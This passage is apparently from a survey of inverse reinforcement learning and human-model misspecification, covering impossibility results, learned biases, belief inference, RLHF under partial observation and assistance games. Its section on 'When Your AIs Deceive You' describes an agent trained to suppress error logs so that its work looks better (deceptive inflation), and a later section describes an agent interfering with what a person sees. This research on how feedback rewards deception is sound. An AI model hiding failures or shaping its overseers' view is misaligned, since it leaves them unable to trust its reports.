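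An agent that assumes nothing about how a person plans can have high regret, even if it knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Mindermann and Armstrong show this by applying an earlier result from Everitt and colleagues, who found that if an agent can't rule out any reward function, then for every policy it might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

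Three years earlier, Christiano (2015), in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, had reached a similar view without a theorem. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because the agent lacks neither data nor computation, but he considers it wide open.

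An agent that copied the table would do only as well as the person. To do better, it has to know which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Predicting the person more accurately doesn't help, because a perfect prediction would include the mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that the question of how to model errors may have no good answer, and that progress in cognitive science might only show that it was never well defined.

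### What a few assumptions can do

People guess each other's preferences all the time, and their guesses often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which they didn't get from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish how many of these assumptions an agent needs. Perhaps a few weak ones are enough.

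Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An agent that assumes people make only random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. An agent that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

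Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the human model. It takes the layout of a task and a reward function, and returns a policy. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- *The agent knows the person's reward in some tasks.* It trains the network on those tasks and then freezes it. For each remaining task, it searches for the reward that makes the network reproduce the person's behaviour.
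- *The person is close to optimal.* The agent first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person.

The experiment simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. It used twelve kinds of person: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. The agent was given 8,000 example policies and, in the version with some known rewards, the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the highest possible true reward that the agent would earn by planning perfectly with its inferred reward.

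| How the agent modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is what the impossibility theorem predicts. The version in that row was also the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal behaviour. Its network and rewards together predicted behaviour well, but the rewards on their own were worthless, which is the situation Christiano worried about.

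Shah and colleagues had reservations about the learned models because a neural network is an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for an optimal person rose to 98.1%, from 86–89% for the learned models. They concluded that this loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because precision helped only when the planner's assumptions about noise were roughly right. Averaged over all twelve kinds of person, the exact planner scored only 71.9%, because it scored less than 10% on two of the noisy kinds.

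Assuming optimality worked quite well in this test for people who were biased but not noisy (83–88%), probably because they usually still reached the best square, and an agent that knows the best square can go there and stay. The hallway is harder in this respect, because a habit can keep someone out of the best room forever.

An agent can allow for that too, if its designer thinks of it. Suppose the designer gives a 20% prior probability to the person going left by pure habit, whatever the rooms are worth, and keeps the Boltzmann model with β = 2 for the other 80%. The agent's confidence in "kitchen good, workshop worthless" now behaves differently as the mornings go by:

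| Mornings, all left | Boltzmann model only | With a 20% chance of habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 91% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 51% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 40% |

A person with β = 2 who prefers the kitchen would still go right about one morning in eight. Twenty lefts in a row would therefore be much less likely if the person were choosing each morning than if they were acting out of habit. As the run gets longer, the agent becomes more confident that it is watching a habit, and its beliefs about the rooms move back towards the prior of 33%.

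The 20% and the fixed value of β are both normative assumptions. If the agent also considered very large values of β, a reliable person who prefers the kitchen would explain the unbroken run as well as a habit does, and observing more of the same mornings could not distinguish the two. The agent could distinguish them on a morning when the reward is known. For example, if the kitchen is closed for repairs, and the person knows this and still turns left, the agent has good evidence of habit.

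### What a wrong model costs

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for an agent with unlimited data. They consider a weaker guarantee, that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and a stronger one, that it ranks all policies in the same order.

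An agent that assumes exact optimality gets neither guarantee if the person departs from optimality in any way. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the weaker guarantee for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The person's mistakes don't need to follow the Boltzmann formula, because the agent will infer a reward that makes the most frequent action the best one. But the stronger guarantee holds only if the person does follow the formula and the agent's only error is in the value of β. An agent that uses the maximum causal entropy model gets the full ranking right only if its only error is in how much the person values variety.

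This supports Shah, who told Filan that he had changed his mind and now thinks a human model mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and to rank better actions as more likely. He considers a Boltzmann model a sensible way to do both. If the workshop is really the better room, the guarantee doesn't cover the habit in the hallway, because the person's most frequent action is then not their best one.

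A wrong β is fairly harmless. The agent can learn only the product of β and the reward from the person's choices, so a wrong β leads it to infer a rescaled reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the relative error in β, so the bound is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error. The agent can compensate for a wrong β in this way only if its hypotheses include the rescaled reward.

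Errors in the discount factor or the transition function are more serious. Skalse and Abate find that either kind of error breaks even the weaker guarantee under almost any natural human model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the inferred reward can be as a result. It uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. Any error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5.

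Even a tiny error can do this. Suppose the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.91, and a reward function includes a bonus of 900 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty counts as 900 at the moment of entering, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. The agent therefore cannot tell whether they are part of the person's reward. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, so together they lower the value of entering the kitchen by 10. That would outweigh the rewards of 0 and 1 in the hallway, and larger bonuses and penalties would leave a larger difference.

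Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model, Boltzmann included, guarantees a small error in the reward when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Suppose one person values the kitchen 0.01 more than the workshop, and another values it 0.01 less. At β = 2, they go left on 50.5% and 49.5% of mornings. A small error in the observed frequency could lead an agent to mistake one person for the other, although their preferences are opposite. In this example, though, the mistake would reduce the person's reward by only 0.01 a morning. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so some errors that are enormous by that measure would do little harm.

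A designer could avoid some of these results by restricting the possible rewards, for instance by excluding enormous bonuses and penalties. This works only if the true reward is among those that remain, which the data can't confirm.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but it also begins with a negative result. When actions are continuous, then for any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every state, yet the agent's estimate of that person's reward parameters has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

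In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. The agent sees one pick, say 0.95, and infers a θ near 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the agent's model assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.95. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts, yet the pick the agent saw points to a θ near 0.

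A person is unlikely to have a quirk exactly where the agent looks. Hong and colleagues prove that under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average difference between the person's policy and the model. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate it.

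Hong and colleagues then checked the relationship in simulations of people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed human model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. No small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred reward.

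Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. The experiments also came out well for a simpler reason, which is that the agent had only one number to infer: the value of the goal in the grid tasks and the position of the pad in Lunar Lander. Most of the troublesome pairs of rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs can't arise with a single unknown. The experiments are therefore good evidence that better human models help when the designer already knows most of the reward, but weak evidence about an agent that has to learn a separate reward for every state.

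### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan found that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the agent knows how the person is irrational.

A rational person's choices show only which option is best. Someone with rewards (1, 0) for the kitchen and workshop always goes left to the kitchen, and so does someone with rewards (0.6, 0.4). If both people are instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, the first goes left on 88% of mornings and the second on 60%, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer the kitchen. Chan and colleagues prove that there are choices between two actions, with as many candidate rewards as one likes, in which a rational person reveals nothing about the reward and a Boltzmann-rational person eventually reveals it completely.

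Consistent biases can help in the same way. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, using four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise.

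| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

In small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, every bias tested except loss aversion made the simulated person, at some strength of the bias, more informative about the reward than a rational person. Moderate optimism was the most informative.

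These gains can disappear if the agent has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues let an agent assume Boltzmann rationality about people with other biases, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't see a large one further off, the agent infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. An approximate model was often enough to prevent this. An agent that knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an agent that knew the person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

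All of these people were simulated, because testing on real people poses a problem for the whole field. To measure how well an agent infers real people's rewards, researchers would need to know those rewards already. They would have to infer the rewards from behaviour or from what people say, using a human model of their own.

An agent with a correct model of a person's bias may still not know what to do about it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) deals with people whose impatience changes with time, such as someone who would wait from day 30 to day 31 for an extra $10 but won't wait from today to tomorrow. In some environments, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in such a person but have different optimal policies for someone who discounts at a constant rate. An agent trying to help the person act more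 consistently would need to know which reward function was right, but it could not learn this from the person's behaviour.

### A person who is still learning

Every model so far assumes that the person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone who has just moved in may not know which room they prefer. Suppose they try the workshop for three mornings, dislike it, and go to the kitchen for the next seven. The Boltzmann model with β = 2 counts all ten mornings equally and gives a 58% probability that they like both rooms the same. With only the last seven mornings as data, it would give a 98% probability that they prefer the kitchen.

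*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an agent can infer from a person who sees the reward of each action they take and improves with experience. The agent sees only the actions. The results depend on how the person learns.

One option is to model the person as a *no-regret learner*. This assumes only that their average loss per choice, compared with always having taken the best action, shrinks towards zero. The agent can then find the best action by assuming that whatever the person did last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the bound on the person's own losses. When there are several states, the agent remembers the person's last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

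The agent can't learn the rest of the reward function in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using the example of a person who always takes the same action. That person has no regret if the action is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, or if all actions are worth the same. No estimate is close to both reward functions, so in at least one case the agent's total error grows in proportion to the number of observations. Likewise, the person who always goes left may be indifferent between the rooms or strongly prefer the kitchen, and the agent would see the same behaviour either way.

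The person may instead choose by the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. Such a person never stops making mistakes, and eventually makes each one at a rate that depends on how bad it is. The agent can therefore recover the differences between the rewards from how often the person takes each action, as in the GenPQR example. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the agent's total error grows only slightly faster. The agent's average error then becomes nearly ten times smaller with a hundred times as many observations.

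This guarantee holds only if the agent knows β and the person has tried every action at least once. It also becomes weaker the more rarely the person takes their least favourite action, which is the same logarithm problem as in the coffee pot example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the Boltzmann formula is a strange description of someone with limited abilities, since a person would have to know the value of every action precisely to make mistakes at the rates the formula gives.

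The kind of learner a person is matters most when circumstances change. An agent that has watched a no-regret learner knows that the person prefers the kitchen, but if the kitchen is closed one morning, the agent can't infer from this preference whether to unlock the workshop or suggest going back to bed.

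## Allowing for what the person knows and sees

Suppose the person in the hallway thinks the workshop is locked. They will go left every morning, even if they would much rather be in the workshop. Actions depend on what people believe as well as on what they want, so an agent that sees only the actions has to infer both.

The person now chooses by the Q-values that follow from their own beliefs, b, which may be wrong. If the agent considers rewards and beliefs independent beforehand, it updates them together:

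P(R, b | a) ∝ P(a | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

Take the same three hypotheses about the rooms, with β = 2. If the agent is sure that the person thinks the workshop is locked, it expects a left turn whatever the rewards are. Seeing one then changes nothing, and the workshop's expected reward stays at 0.5. If the agent is sure that the person knows the door is open, the expected reward falls to 0.246, as before. At even odds, the probability of a left turn is the average of the two cases:

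| Rewards (kitchen, workshop) | P(left), thinks it is locked | P(left), knows it is open | Average | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.418 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.119 | 0.560 | 0.249 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.333 |

The left turn lowers the workshop's expected reward only to about 0.415 and raises the probability that the person thinks the workshop is locked from 50% to 67%. A right turn would rule out that belief and raise the workshop's expected reward to 0.754, the same value as if the agent had never considered the belief.

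Watching more mornings doesn't help much. After ten left turns in a row, the agent is 91% sure that the person thinks the workshop is locked, and the workshop's expected reward is back up to 0.457. The habit in the previous section had a similar effect, but a belief can change when someone corrects it. Suppose the agent tells the person after the first morning that the workshop is open. If the person accepts this and still goes left, the workshop's expected reward falls to 0.20.

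### What an observer can get wrong

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans list three things about a person that an observer can misunderstand, with wrong conclusions about their values as a result:

- *Their actions.* An observer who thinks someone could have done something, when they couldn't, may conclude that they strongly preferred not to. If the data are videos, the observer also has to work out what the actions were. A pilot who hits back at an attacker may be acting on reflex, and software that labels the blow as an ordinary action has already taken a side on whether it reflects the pilot's values.
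- *Their information.* Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew this may infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want the side effects.
- *Their long-term plans.* Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal and a small error elsewhere could do worse.

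The available data make long-term plans especially hard to infer. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, and their longer records cover only what people do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam the student is studying for.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers what a person wants, what they believe and how they discount the future from the same actions. The person walks through a small grid of streets to choose a restaurant. The model evaluates many combinations of restaurant values, beliefs about which places are open, levels of random noise and degrees of impatience. A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) times its full value, where k is the degree of impatience, so nearby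 rewards are tempting. A "naive" person doesn't foresee giving in to temptation, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

In one episode, someone takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe, although a shorter one leads past a doughnut shop. If the person knows everything about the restaurants, the model can explain this only as avoiding temptation or as very noisy choice. Evans and colleagues then suppose that a noodle shop on the long route is closed and that the person may not know this. The person might then have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe after finding the shop closed. If they probably thought the noodle shop was open, their route is evidence that they like noodles, even though they never ate any. The route is not evidence about noodles if they knew the shop was closed, just as a left turn is not evidence about a workshop that the person thinks is locked.

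These characters are fictional and have no true preferences, so the researchers checked the model against human judgments. They told 120 people that the character knew all the facts and had gone to the Vegetarian Cafe before. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who were not told this, wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories. The model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each episode, and both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of impatience.

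In a final test, 50 people saw a character choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. With 50 people, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split. The result is decent evidence that people don't simply count choices, but it only weakly supports the claim that they share the model's conclusion.

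Ignoring a person's bias can make an agent confidently wrong for a while. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days, a model that allowed only for random noise gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the model attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that also allowed for impatience never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

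### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. In the notation of this problem, the person plans with a transition function that differs from the real one. The previous section mentioned that even a small mismatch between the transition function the agent assumes and the one the person uses can ruin the inferred reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to learn the person's version from behaviour:

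1. Watch the person attempt several tasks whose rewards the agent already knows.
2. Find the transition function under which those actions would have been nearly optimal, using a soft Boltzmann model.
3. Use that transition function to interpret what the person does in new tasks.

One training task is not enough for the agent to learn what a person thinks their actions do. If someone keeps failing to reach a target, the agent could explain every action by supposing that they think any button takes them straight there. But that belief wouldn't explain why the person presses different buttons when the target moves. The agent can also limit how strange the person's beliefs can be by assuming that they only mix up the available actions.

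Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simulated person in a 7 × 7 grid whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person understood the controls, failed to learn the rewards. An agent that first learned the person's beliefs on tasks with known rewards then recovered accurate rewards. A third method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Mindermann and Armstrong's impossibility theorem suggests that learning the beliefs first works better because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone does not.

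They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues used. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did, so an assistant worked out where each player expected a key press to take the lander and chose the action that would come closest to taking it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

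This study tested assistance. The evidence that the method improves reward inference comes only from the simulated grid. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander may be easier to fly whatever the player believes about it.

### Feedback from someone who saw only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the agent has watched a person act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, the agent acts and a person compares the results. The person's choices still depend on what they believe happened.

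*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what goes wrong when the person sees only part of what the agent did. Let G(s) be the total reward of a sequence of states s. The person sees observations o instead, and assigns probability B(s | o) to each sequence that might have produced them. The person compares two sets of observations by the Boltzmann formula, using the expected value of G under these beliefs. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so with unlimited data it selects the policy whose results look best to them.

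Lang and colleagues define two ways such a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better because the person overestimates its results more. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real reward so that the person underestimates its results less. Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It shows that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

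The proof uses the fact that how good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its average overestimate must be larger than the best policy's or its average underestimate smaller.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10 and failing costs 5. The agent can suppress error messages, and a failure that it hides costs 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The table gives the true and apparent value of each option in two situations:

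| What the agent does | 50% chance of success, person 50% suspicious: true / apparent | 10% chance of success, person 90% suspicious: true / apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

In the first situation, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, and would do so unless the person was more than 5/6 sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious person would take a silent log to mean that it had hidden a failure. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt another installation that will probably fail, and to leave the errors visible.

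An agent that knows the person's beliefs can only partly correct for them. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons determine G only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which consists of every change to the rewards whose effect averages to zero under each belief the person might form. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the comparisons determine only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for success with the errors suppressed, and an offsetting penalty for ordinary success, fits the feedback perfectly, but an agent that learned it would still hide errors.

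Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four simulated cases. A version that knew the person's beliefs chose the right one in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that the person thinks in features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is really present in a sequence, ε(o) how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing o, and w how much they value each feature. Then:

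true value = λ(s) · w, and feedback = ε(o) · w

In one experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by watching videos of it. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because they thought it was holding the ball. An agent that knew what they believed could attribute the reward to grasping rather than hovering.

An agent that knows both lists for every case can find all the true values if each λ(s) is a weighted sum of the ε(o). Lang and Forré call such a model of the person's beliefs *complete*. Suppose the features are "grasped the ball" and "damaged the ball". The person sees one video, believes (1, 0), meaning grasped and undamaged, and rates it 5. They see another, believe (1, 1) and rate it 2. Damage without a grasp, (0, 1), is the second list minus the first, so its value is 2 − 5 = −3, although the person has never rated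 such a case. If the person could never notice damage in a video, every list of their beliefs would end in 0, and the agent could not learn from their feedback how much they mind damage.

In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré show that the agent can use different features if it can translate them linearly into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs, and if the resulting model is complete. They propose that later experiments take these features from the internal representations of large AI models. The agent would still need to know what the person believed about each observation.

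### When the agent controls what the person sees

In the CUDA example, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because it rewards the agent for looking good. An assistance game removes this incentive because both players' reward depends on what actually happens. Emmons and colleagues ask whether the agent would still withhold information when the players see only part of the state. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the state and the reward but give the person a more informative signal.

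If the agent knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent doesn't interfere with what the person sees. In one version of the installation problem, for instance, the agent does best to turn logging on, so that the person can see whether CUDA is installed before running an experiment.

The result changes when the agent has private information. Suppose the person wants to pick one of ten versions of CUDA from a list, and only the agent knows which ones are compatible with the person's other software. If the agent can't send messages but can remove versions from the list, its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. In some games like this, every optimal pair of policies involves this kind of interference. Interference is unnecessary if the agent can send the person free and unlimited messages, but real messages take time to read and people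 can misunderstand them.

Calling this interference may seem odd, because a person who knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. They prove that interference in this second sense is never necessary, since every game has an optimal pair of policies without it.

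That theorem assumes that the person plays their part in the optimal pair, which can require odd behaviour. Suppose an agent wants to know whether someone prefers computers built for graphics processors (GPUs) or for ordinary processors (CPUs), because it will later have to choose for them. Today, only two CPU machines are available. The person could use their choice between the two as a code for their general preference, but nobody would do that without an agreement. If the person instead picks the machine they like better, the agent learns most by deceiving them about their options, disguising one machine as a GPU machine and watching which they choose. Being able to communicate freely in both directions also removes this incentive to deceive, because the person can say which they prefer.

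Interference can also help when the person makes mistakes. In another example, one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. With a full manual, the person knows which option is better and by how much. With a summary, they know only which is better, so they expect the better option to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 gets an average reward of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. They do worse with the manual because they make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. The summary's advantage is small and comes from the shape of the Boltzmann formula, so it is weak evidence that real people would benefit from knowing less.

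The researchers also simulated a choice among five products. The person could see one attribute of each product, and the agent could see the other attribute for some of them. When the agent had no private information, hiding products did only harm. The more the agent knew, the more products it should hide, but hiding too many wasted what the person knew.

An agent that filters someone's options has to account for that filtering when it interprets their choices. If the person picks the fourth version of CUDA from a shortened list, their choice is not evidence that they would have rejected the versions they never saw.

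### When each side knows something the other does not

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models an agent deciding whether to consult a person before acting. In the model, only the person knows their reward function, and only the agent knows whether its intended action is safe. The agent either goes ahead or asks, and at the same time the person decides whether they would step in if asked. Both receive the person's reward, minus any penalty for asking or stepping in. The game can be repeated, but only beliefs carry over between rounds.

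In the main example, a warehouse robot plans to pull an item off a shelf at high speed. Its sensors detect that a bracket is about to give way, which the person supervising it can't see. For this person, the manoeuvre is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. They think there is a 30% chance that it isn't, so they expect a value of 0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49 and would let the robot proceed. The robot gives 50% probability to this reward function and 50% to that of a person who would never want to stop the manoeuvre. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and stepping in carries none.

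Tong proves two results for a single round with two possible types on each side:

- *The person treats a question as a warning.* The best joint policy is for the robot to ask only when it knows of a hazard. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that the person would mind is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The person's own estimate of the hazard doesn't affect this threshold, because the question itself tells them about the hazard.
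- *The person ignores what the question implies.* The robot should then ask only if, in addition, the person already gave the hazard a probability above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. This person's 30% is too low. The robot expects them to let it proceed anyway, so it saves the cost of asking and brings down the shelf.

Over repeated rounds, the person can learn about the hazard from the results. Tong gives bounds on how long this takes on average, but in the warehouse each lesson is likely to come from a dropped or toppled load. The robot can also ask even though the person will ignore it this round, so that they take the hazard seriously from the next round on. Asking whenever there is a hazard is better than never asking if the probability that the person would mind is above 0.12/γ. The best policy over many rounds is still unknown, as is what happens when actions change the state of the warehouse.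 The robot has no reason to bluff in this model, since both players want the same thing.

Until the person takes the hazard seriously, the robot can't learn what they value from whether they step in. Someone who would hate a collapsed shelf and someone who would never stop the manoeuvre both let it proceed, so the robot can't tell from their trust which of them it is working for.

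## Interpreting a person who is acting to teach

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example in which someone wants to show an agent that a blue block belongs next to a green one. The green block is beside a red block, and the blue block is further away. Sliding the blue block over would leave it close to both of the others, so an observer couldn't tell which neighbour mattered. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear, because the red block stays behind. In experiments with simulated robot arms trained to stack blocks, a learner improved faster when its teacher avoided ambiguous demonstrations and the learner had practised inferring goals from its own movements. The benefit was largest when there were few demonstrations.

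The human models in the earlier sections describe someone who acts as though nobody were learning from them. A person who knows that an agent will later act on their behalf also has reason to consider how their actions will affect what the agent does. An efficient path leaves the agent unsure how rewarding most other states are. If the agent may later have to act in those states, it can be worth some effort now for the person to show it how rewarding they are.

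### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a two-move game. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The agent then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Only the person knows θ, and the agent initially considers all values equally likely.

An expert who ignores the agent makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options are worth the same. If the agent expects this behaviour and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. After seeing one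 of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

Now suppose θ is really 0.49:

| Person makes | Worth | Agent then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

When θ = 0.49, making one of each gives the person 0.02 less reward now but raises the value of the agent's output from 45.9 to 50. For any θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. These totals are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92.

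Behaving like an expert is therefore not the best response to an agent that expects experts. If the agent learns the person's new rule, it will take one of each to mean that the value lies in a range around 0.5 instead of at exactly 0.5, but it will still make 50 of each. Its other two responses also stay the same, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

The benefit is small in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.27. It would be only about 69.28 even if the agent knew θ from the start, so the person's one action gives the agent nearly all the useful information about θ.

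### Instructive demonstrations

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule for choosing a demonstration. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the agent learns by matching feature totals, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The person picks the path τ that maximises:

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, and θ is the list of true weights, so the first term is the path's total reward. φ_θ is the list of average totals the agent would expect from someone with those weights. The second term penalises paths whose totals differ from those averages, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to teach.

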